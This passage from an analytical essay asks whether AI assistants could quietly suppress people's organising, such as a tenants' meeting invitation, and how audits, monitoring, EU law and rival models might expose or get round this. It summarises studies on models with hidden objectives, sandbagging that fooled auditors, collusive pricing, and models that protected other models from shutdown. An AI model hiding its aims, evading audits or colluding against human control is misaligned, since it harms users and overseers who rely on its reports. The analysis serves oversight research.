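Private blocking is also harder to measure than the deletion of public posts. King and colleagues could count deleted posts because they had copies of them. When an assistant refuses a request in a private chat, only the user sees the refusal, and she doesn't know whether others asked for the same thing or got it. A distorted summary may go unnoticed, since neither Joan nor Mr Pike sees both versions.

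People may not look for blocked information even when they can easily get it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free access to a tool for bypassing China's internet censorship and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the others spent time on blocked foreign news sites. Free access alone therefore changed very little. But the researchers also encouraged some students to read foreign news, partly by rewarding correct answers to quizzes about it. Those students kept reading after the encouragement stopped, and their knowledge and opinions changed.

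But the students were ignoring news from strangers. Someone who has invited 59 neighbours to a meeting is waiting for their replies, so she has a reason to wonder why they haven't arrived.

### How people have found out

The Citizen Lab exposed WeChat's filter by sending messages between its own accounts and checking which ones arrived. It needed only a few accounts, because WeChat filtered messages for everyone who had registered with a mainland Chinese phone number. Researchers could test assistants in much the same way, by sending an invitation from one account and reading the digest that another account receives.

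WeChat continued filtering after the practice was exposed. In 2020 the Citizen Lab found it blocking combinations of keywords about the coronavirus outbreak. Researchers had known about the filter for more than three years by then, but the people users wanted to reach were still on WeChat.

Users reacted very differently to a block they could not miss. In September 2014, during the pro-democracy protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram on the mainland. Hobbs and Roberts (2018), in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that the block led millions of people to get virtual private networks, which bypass such controls. Many then joined Twitter and Facebook, which the government had blocked for years. People who had shown no interest in politics began to read blocked political pages on Wikipedia.

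Instagram's users all lost something they used every day at the same moment, so each could tell that the problem was not their own phone. The Egyptian government avoided this kind of reaction by shrinking its loaves gradually. An assistant that stopped helping with strikes overnight would probably cause an outcry, much as Grok's altered answers did when Grok posted them publicly. The evidence gives much less reason to expect that users would notice if an assistant had never been very good at delivering invitations, since they would have nothing to compare it with.

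People also find out by accident, and a system that blocks more messages gives them more chances to do so. Suppose that all 59 of Joan's neighbours miss her invitation, and that each has a 2 per cent chance of mentioning this to her before the meeting. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁹, or about 70 per cent. If only Mr Pike misses it, the chance is 2 per cent. Even if he did mention it, Joan would learn only that a message had gone astray, which often happens, and not why.

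### How many tests it would take

Testers can't rely on accidents, but they can plan for enough tests to separate a pattern from bad luck. Suppose they write pairs of requests that differ only in purpose, such as a rent strike and a garden party, and that an assistant refuses 2 per cent of the garden parties and 5 per cent of the rent strikes. The number of requests they need in each group is roughly

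n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives the testers an 80 per cent chance of catching a real one. With rates of 0.02 and 0.05, the formula gives about 585, and a slightly more exact version gives about 590. (Both versions treat the groups as separate samples. Careful pairing might reduce the number.)

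A script could send 590 pairs in an afternoon, so testers could easily find a difference of this size. A smaller difference would take far more requests, about 3,800 in each group if the assistant refused 3 per cent of the rent-strike requests instead of 5. With only 32 requests in each group, the testers could expect to catch a difference only if the refusal rate for rent strikes reached roughly 25 per cent.

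This calculation applies when the assistant treats all users alike. If it blocks only certain people, the testers also have to find one of them. Suppose that it targets one user in 10,000, and that researchers check 10,000 users chosen at random. The chance that they find at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If one user in 10,000 were blocked, auditors would have to check about 30,000 users at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one who was affected. In a country with 50 million users, blocking at that rate would affect 5,000 people, who could easily include the organisers of every important tenants' association and union branch.

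Both calculations assume that tests look like real use and that testers recognise blocking when they see it. The first assumption is doubtful for a new account with no contacts or history, which looks very little like Joan's. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also cites evidence that leading models can behave differently during evaluations. Researchers could instead ask real users to donate their messages and digests, but those users and everyone who had written to them would lose some privacy.

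The assumption about recognition matters just as much. A refusal is easy to recognise, while a summary that omits four promised households looks like any other short summary. If researchers recognise only one case in ten, their chance of finding anything drops sharply:

| Share of users targeted | Chance of a find in 10,000 checks, if researchers recognise every case | If they recognise one case in ten |
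|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 1% |

Random checks are a poor way to look for something this rare. Anyone who wanted to stop people from organising would target organisers, so researchers should check organisers too. If one organiser in 20 were affected, and researchers could recognise the blocking, checking 60 organisers would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding a case. Unions and campaign groups could run such checks without a company's permission by asking a sample of their members what arrived and comparing it with what the organisers had sent.

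### Watching chatbots from outside

A single test also goes out of date, because a company can change its model or the model's instructions the next day. Dai, Lurie and colleagues therefore built AI Watchman, which repeats the same tests at regular intervals and publishes the results (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). They gathered Wikipedia text on 421 social issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat it. Wikipedia's tone is neutral, so a model that refuses is probably reacting to the subject rather than the wording.

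The models refused between 1.2 and 3.9 per cent of the time. AI Watchman confirmed OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1. It also detected unannounced changes. In August 2025 GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more text about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion medication, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on sending it by post. Dai and colleagues did not establish why either change happened, but their small academic team detected both without help from the companies.

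Continuous monitoring produces false alarms. AI Watchman groups its issues into 52 categories. If its operators tested each category for a change at the usual 5 per cent significance level, they could expect two or three false alarms per model in every round (52 × 0.05 = 2.6), so they would have to use a stricter standard or wait to see whether a change persists.

Repeating an encyclopedia article is also a different task from delivering an invitation. An assistant could repeat everything Wikipedia has on trade unions and still drop the date of a strike from a summary. AI Watchman tests models directly, so it would not catch a filter that a mail company added to its own product. A monitor could adapt the method fairly easily by sending the same paired invitations through the same mail assistants every week.

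A falling refusal rate can hide continued censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, asked models about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the killings around Tiananmen Square. Over three generations of one model family, the refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, while the answers moved towards the government's version of events and reached the top of Frank's scale for measuring such steering. Refusal counts also miss deflections, as Liu and colleagues point out.

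Frank's work also suggests that tests can overstate censorship. In a first survey of 46 models, with eight questions per condition, many appeared to treat Chinese political subjects differently from matching Western ones. With 32 questions, most of these differences disappeared, and the rest were concentrated in a few Chinese models. Testers need AI judges to read thousands of answers, but these judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as human readers did. A monitor that relied on them might wrongly report evasion in many assistants.

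When a developer publishes a model's weights, researchers can also alter the model and compare its answers. Frank located the internal signal that marked a subject as politically sensitive in four such models, removed it, and asked the questions again. Three then gave accurate answers, revealing information that had been missing from their earlier ones. The fourth made up events. Nobody outside OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can do this with ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, because the weights of those models are unpublished.

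### Searching a model for a hidden aim

All these tests look for blocking that has already begun. Developers would prefer to find an unwanted aim before they release a model, and several groups have practised this on models they trained to misbehave.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise. The researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then examined the model, knowing only that something might be wrong with it. The three teams that had its weights and training data found the hidden aim. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the aim. Most outside researchers who study ChatGPT today have the same limited access as the fourth team.

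Four teams and one model are too few to support a general rule, so *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 models, each of which had one of 14 hidden behaviours and rarely admitted to it. An AI agent investigated a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 per cent with the best additional tool, which used a second model to produce many varied prompts. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped less, and success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

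One of the hidden behaviours, scepticism about AI regulation, would matter a great deal to people trying to restrain AI. Some models expressed it, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one group of these models, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 14 or 15 with the most effective tools.

Newer auditors may do better than these figures suggest, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic has since replaced. But the figures may also overstate how easy such behaviours are to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a behaviour added by brief extra training could be easier to find than one that developed gradually.

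A harder exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute went worse for the auditors. Taylor and colleagues gave them five models and asked them to work out which ones were hiding their abilities during tests. After 160 hours of work, they had classified only one correctly. They had missed a model that was hiding its abilities and wrongly flagged all three that were not. When the organisers also let them train the models, they caught the one they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly. The opposing team had set out to fool them, and an accidental fault might be easier to find. Even so, this is a poor result for auditors who had far more access than the public does.

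Knowing what to look for could help auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to think of the right explanation, whereas checking an explanation was easy. An auditor who already suspects that an assistant treats rent strikes differently from garden parties can test this directly with paired requests. AuditBench is therefore a better guide to whether auditors would find an unknown aim than to whether they would catch this behaviour. But the auditors at the AI Security Institute knew they were looking for hidden abilities and still did badly, so this advantage may not be enough against a model trained to fool its testers.

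### What European law will require of ChatGPT

Outside testers have to infer what a company's systems did to other people's messages, while the company may be able to check its own records. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission moved to open some of those records by designating ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. According to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), no other chatbot had received such a status before. The status applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million.

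Press accounts disagree about when the new duties begin. Stanciuc gives the end of November 2026, and PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December. The European Commission's official announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, sets the deadline at four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", so OpenAI still has some weeks left in early December 2026.

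OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that its service poses to elections, public security and fundamental rights, among other things. The EU's charter includes freedom of assembly, so an assessment could reasonably cover blocking people who try to organise, though the announcement doesn't mention this. OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit at least once a year, under the article reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. According to the audit rules on Eurlexa, the first audit covers a period that starts four months after notification. The auditors have up to a year from then to finish, so the first report on ChatGPT might not arrive until about January 2028.

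Access to data could do more than the audits to expose selective blocking. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, allows regulators to require a company to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms. It also allows approved academic researchers to request internal data to study risks to the public. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), these requests can cover records of what individual users saw, results of experiments on users, and logs of changes to moderation systems. Researchers could use such records to count refusals across millions of private chats, much as King and colleagues counted deleted posts. They could also check whether an assistant treated a few thousand people differently, without first finding one of them by chance.

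Getting the data may take persistence. A company can ask the regulator to amend a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing them over would endanger security or trade secrets. PPC Land reports that by the end of 2025, researchers had withdrawn six of the first eight applications to the German regulator. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) describes legal, technical and organisational barriers that researchers still face. Applications for ChatGPT data go to the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* also describes a simpler route, by which researchers apply directly to the company, but this covers only data that are already public, which would exclude private chats.

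It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission chose the search-engine category because ChatGPT can search the web, and the 159.1 million users are those who use that function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) relays an example from Politico. If someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, the Act should apply, but it may not apply to a conversation about whom to vote for. By the same logic, the Act might cover Joan's search for the rules on rent increases but not the help she gets with her invitation.

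The Commission may be able to reach further than this, because the Act requires a company to assess risks from "related systems" as well as from the service itself. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the chat function could count as a related system. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, which suggests that regulators are least likely to reach private messages. In August, Gemini's app, Claude and the assistants that summarise people's mail had no such designation.

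Enforcement is slow even where the Act clearly applies. The Commission designated the online shop Temu in May 2024 and opened proceedings that October, but did not fine it until May 2026. Two years may be quick enough to stop a company that favours its own products, but in the weak version of the argument about a misaligned AI, the blocking would only have to last until some other process had taken power away from people.

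## Whether rival assistants and channels without AI could get round a block

Tenants who discover a block may be able to get round it themselves without waiting for a regulator. The last step of the argument about a misaligned AI assumes that they couldn't do so in time. That assumption is almost certainly wrong for a building the size of Joan's, because sixty households can organise in a few evenings without any assistant. It is more plausible for people who live in different cities and have never met. They would probably try a rival assistant first, but rival assistants are more alike than people would expect from their brands.

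### Why rivals might fail together

Suppose Joan's assistant and its two main competitors all hold back invitations to tenants' meetings. Three explanations are possible, and each leaves her a different way to get round the block.

*One model runs behind all the brands.* This requires only commercial agreements like the one between Apple and Google. Joan can get round the block by choosing a product that runs on another company's model, if she can find out which model it uses.

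*Separate models have the same flaw.* Developers train their models on much of the same text and with similar methods, so the models could develop the same flaw without any contact between them. Switching to another company's assistant might not help Joan, but rewording the invitation might, because nothing would be deliberately blocking her.

*Separate models cooperate.* Each model would need a reason to hold messages back and reason to expect the others to do the same. It would also have to keep holding them back, without its developer noticing, even when delivering them would serve its own user better. This is the hardest of the three to bring about, and the worst for Joan, because cooperating models could adapt to whatever she tried next.

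### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time. Models from the same company matched more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. People who switch from one leading assistant to another may therefore get the same wrong answer again.

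A newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even more agreement. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. Yet on 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on only 17 of the problems.

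Which of these figures matters to Joan depends on whether she can tell when an assistant has failed. If assistants openly refuse, she needs only one that will help, because she can keep trying until she finds it. But if they quietly leave things out, she can't tell which one to trust, and going with the majority is less reliable than using the best model. On Colombian law, a majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

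A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to the case of a message that has to get past many filters. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent (0.75²⁰) would have got no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but the result still suggests that an invitation one assistant ranks low might do badly with many others.

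None of these experiments tested whether models hold back messages. The refusal studies by Liu and colleagues and by Pattison and colleagues are more relevant, and both found that some models help far more often than others. On present evidence, someone whose assistant refuses to help organise a lawful meeting has a good chance of finding another that will.

### A shared preference for AI-written text

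Models do seem to share one flaw, a preference for text written by a model. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) warned that this could lead to discrimination against humans in general. In the final version of that study, five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products, research papers and films. Each model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas human judges did so 36 per cent of the time.

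*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the data to test whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reanalysis would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more. So the models shared a general preference for model-written text rather than each favouring its own.

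None of these studies tested mail. If the same preference affects how assistants rank messages, a note Joan wrote herself might rank below a polished advertisement in every neighbour's digest, whichever company's assistant they used. She could avoid this by having an assistant write the note, but then she would depend on assistants even more.

Rival assistants may also give people similar ideas. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most of their answers used a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found one dominant metaphor, the river, and many rarer ones. They argue that much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question, though some remains after allowing for this. Switching assistants adds some variety. In *The Multilingual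 Artificial Hivemind* (2026), answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.857, compared with 0.750 for answers from different models.

### Whether separate models would cooperate

Models from different companies can reach an outcome that hurts people without ever communicating. Jun Yeong Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek set prices for four competing firms over 200 rounds. Lee measured collusion by

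Δ = (π − π₀) / (π₁ − π₀)

where π is the firms' average profit, π₀ is their profit under ordinary competition and π₁ is what they would earn if they priced as a monopoly. When all four firms used Claude, Δ was 0.79, and with Gemini it was 0.72. DeepSeek reached only 0.24. Markets run by GPT captured none of the extra profit, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

Mixing the models did not reliably help customers. Overall, the mixed markets were about as collusive as the single-model ones, although the market with one firm per model was less collusive than the single-model average. But these firms had instructions to maximise profit and saw one another's prices after every round. An assistant gains nothing by holding back a strike notice, and can't see whether its rivals are doing the same. Lee also used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible,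 so stronger models might behave differently.

Experiments on group loyalty give little sign of an alliance between companies' models. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 open-weight models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. The models adopted it 13.3 per cent of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4 per cent when they were labelled as fellow AI assistants in a group that also included humans, and 6.9 per cent when they were labelled as belonging to a rival model family. Most of these differences disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

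In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) found that agents favour their own group because they have seen its members favour each other. The favouritism almost vanished when the agents saw a record of equal treatment, and it reversed when they saw members favouring the other side. This bias could probably spread among agents that observe one another, but it is not a fixed allegiance to other AIs.

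More worryingly, Fortune (2026) reports that in experiments by Berkeley researchers, models acted without being asked to protect other models from being shut down. This makes cooperation against human control harder to dismiss, but the behavior is still far less than competing products secretly blocking the same people's messages for months.

### Moving to another assistant

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43 per cent relied on different assistants for different tasks. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) gives a much lower figure for using more than one assistant. In the second quarter of 2026, 86 per cent of American users regularly used one chatbot app, 11 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three or more.

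Apptopia counted someone as a user of an app only if they opened it at least five times in a month, and its figures would miss that someone who uses ChatGPT's app also uses Gemini's website. Zou asked people which assistant they mainly used for each kind of task, so an assistant could count even if they rarely opened it. Having tried a rival once may be enough to get round a block, since Joan needs it to write only one invitation.

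An assistant that runs someone's affairs is harder to replace, because the new one needs access to the user's mail, calendar and payments and starts out knowing nothing about them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) argues that leaving is psychologically as well as practically difficult when an assistant remembers years of intimate conversations. It predicts that a right to transfer this history would reduce the problem.

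AI companies have begun to let users transfer saved memories between assistants because they want each other's customers. Anthropic lets people move memories from ChatGPT or Gemini to Claude in about a minute, according to *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* (Tom's Guide). Google announced a similar tool for Gemini in *Make the switch* (2026).

Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* tells users to paste a prompt into their old assistant, which writes out what it remembers, and then to copy the answer into Gemini. An assistant that was already hiding things could leave the tenants' association out of that answer. Users can avoid relying on the old assistant's summary by downloading their full chat history and uploading the file to Gemini. Google offered neither route in the UK in April 2026, so Joan could not have used them.

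*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more optimistic, because agents can do the tedious work of moving someone's data and setting up new connections. It argues that people stay locked in only by context they can't export or by other people's refusal to move. For organisers, that refusal is the bigger obstacle. Joan can switch assistants in an evening, but Mr Pike's assistant could still block her invitation.

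### Models that people run themselves

Once Joan has downloaded an open-weight model to her own computer, no company can change its instructions overnight or withdraw it.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, but the gap varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British estimate of four to seven. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can't prepare for questions they haven't seen.

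These figures describe models too large for a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Compressed to four bits per parameter, as is common, it would need 1,400 gigabytes of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed the same way, would need about 13.5 gigabytes plus some working space, which a good home computer can supply. It would be much weaker than Kimi K3, but drafting an invitation and picking a date do not require the best model. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* sometimes chooses a 27-billion-parameter model over a leading closed one for programming, because using it forces them to follow the work closely.

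Running a model at home removes the company's control over its daily operation, but the downloaded model still has any flaws in its weights. The two small open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested refused some political requests, even about foreign democracies. Skilled users can alter the weights to remove these restrictions, but most people would need someone to do it for them.

### Checking a new model against an old one

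Some supporters of AI coordination tools suggest running an older, trusted model alongside the newest one. Both models would summarise Joan's invitation, and a program would alert Mr Pike if the older model's summary mentioned four promised households and the newer model's didn't. The older model's summary should be more trustworthy because that model would be too weak to scheme effectively.

This works only when the models make different mistakes. If the new model makes a mistake with probability p₁ and the old one with probability p₂, the probability that both make it is

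p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used this formula to study pairs of models judging whether claims were true. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, choosing models from different families reduced ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another method it rose slightly.

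Suppose that each model leaves the four households out of 10 per cent of its summaries. If their errors were independent, both would do so only 1 per cent of the time, and the old model would expose 90 per cent of the new one's omissions. With a correlation of 0.26 it would expose about 67 per cent, and with 0.36 about 58 per cent. (These correlations come from judging facts, so the real ones for summaries could be quite different.)

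Deliberate omissions could be easier to catch than omissions both models make out of habit. If the new model hid the households on purpose and the old one did not, the old model would still mention them at its usual rate, 90 per cent in this example. But a capable new model might learn to mislead a simpler one, especially if it controlled what the old model read. And if a mail service drops the invitation before it reaches either model, comparing their summaries won't reveal the omission.

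Checking with more models helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a panel of nine models from seven families carried about as much information as 2.2 independent voters. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. A few tenants comparing their digests with the original messages might therefore be a better check than a tenth model.

### The tenants' meeting without an assistant

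Joan can do everything on her list by hand. The times below are guesses for a block of sixty flats.

| Step | With assistants | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Find the rules and the neighbours | A few minutes | An hour with ordinary search or at an advice centre; the neighbours are behind numbered doors |
| Draft the invitation | Five minutes | Half an hour |
| Deliver it | Seconds | About three hours, at three minutes a door, over two evenings |
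| Summarise and rank it | Automatic, with some risk of losing details | Unnecessary, because neighbours hear it from Joan |
| Schedule the meeting | A few minutes | Joan picks a date, and some people can't come |
| Pay for the hall | A few minutes | Up to an hour to collect £300, or nothing if they meet in the stairwell |

This takes Joan five or six hours instead of less than one. The result could still be better, because she would choose a date before the deadline for objecting, which the scheduling agents missed. She can also tell the couple upstairs that Mr Pike is coming, so they will come too.

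An encrypted group chat would replace most of the door-to-door visits. Everyone in the group can see who else has received a message, which helps to create common knowledge. The messaging company can't read the messages, but the tenants would also have to keep assistants from reading their screens or sorting their notifications. They would need each other's phone numbers too, which Joan can collect at the door.

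If the landlord owns 1,200 flats in nine cities, Joan can't knock on all the doors. Suppose she rings three tenants, each of them rings three more the next evening, and so on, with nobody called twice. The calls would reach all 1,200 households in seven evenings. But if only 40 per cent of the people reached make their three calls, each person brings in 1.2 others on average, and the calls would take about 30 evenings to reach everyone. The chain could easily die out in the first few. The tenants also have to find one another's numbers, and a search tool or a large tenants' association would help most with this.

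### Whether being slow is enough to lose

If the tenants have two weeks to object to the rent increase, a campaign that takes 30 evenings fails even though nobody has blocked their phone calls. Slowness matters even more in the weak version of the argument about a misaligned AI, where doubling the time people need could work as well as a complete block. This objection applies least to a few heads of government or company directors, who already have each other's numbers, and most to a mass movement of strangers.

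The best reply is that people who can see a block have a reason to get round it, as many of Instagram's users in China did when the government suddenly cut them off. If an assistant is doing the blocking, the simplest way round is to stop using it. To delay everyone, an AI would have to interfere with many messages, and its users might switch to the telephone. If it interfered with only a few, the interference would be harder to detect, but more of the campaign's messages would get through.

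It is uncertain how many people would leave. Kara Lee (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that ChatGPT's American uninstalls rose by 295 per cent in one day when OpenAI made its agreement with the department. Claude reached the top of Apple's American app chart, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) called the movement a boycott in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Yet ChatGPT had only 2 per cent fewer daily American users than a week earlier.

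Those users objected to what a company had done, but ChatGPT still worked for them. People whose own messages had gone missing would have a stronger reason to leave. They also wouldn't all have to leave for good, because a campaign can survive if its first few dozen members turn off their digests and ring each other. But this depends on somebody finding the block early. If the tenants learn of it on the thirteenth day, they have only one evening left to do at least seven evenings' work.
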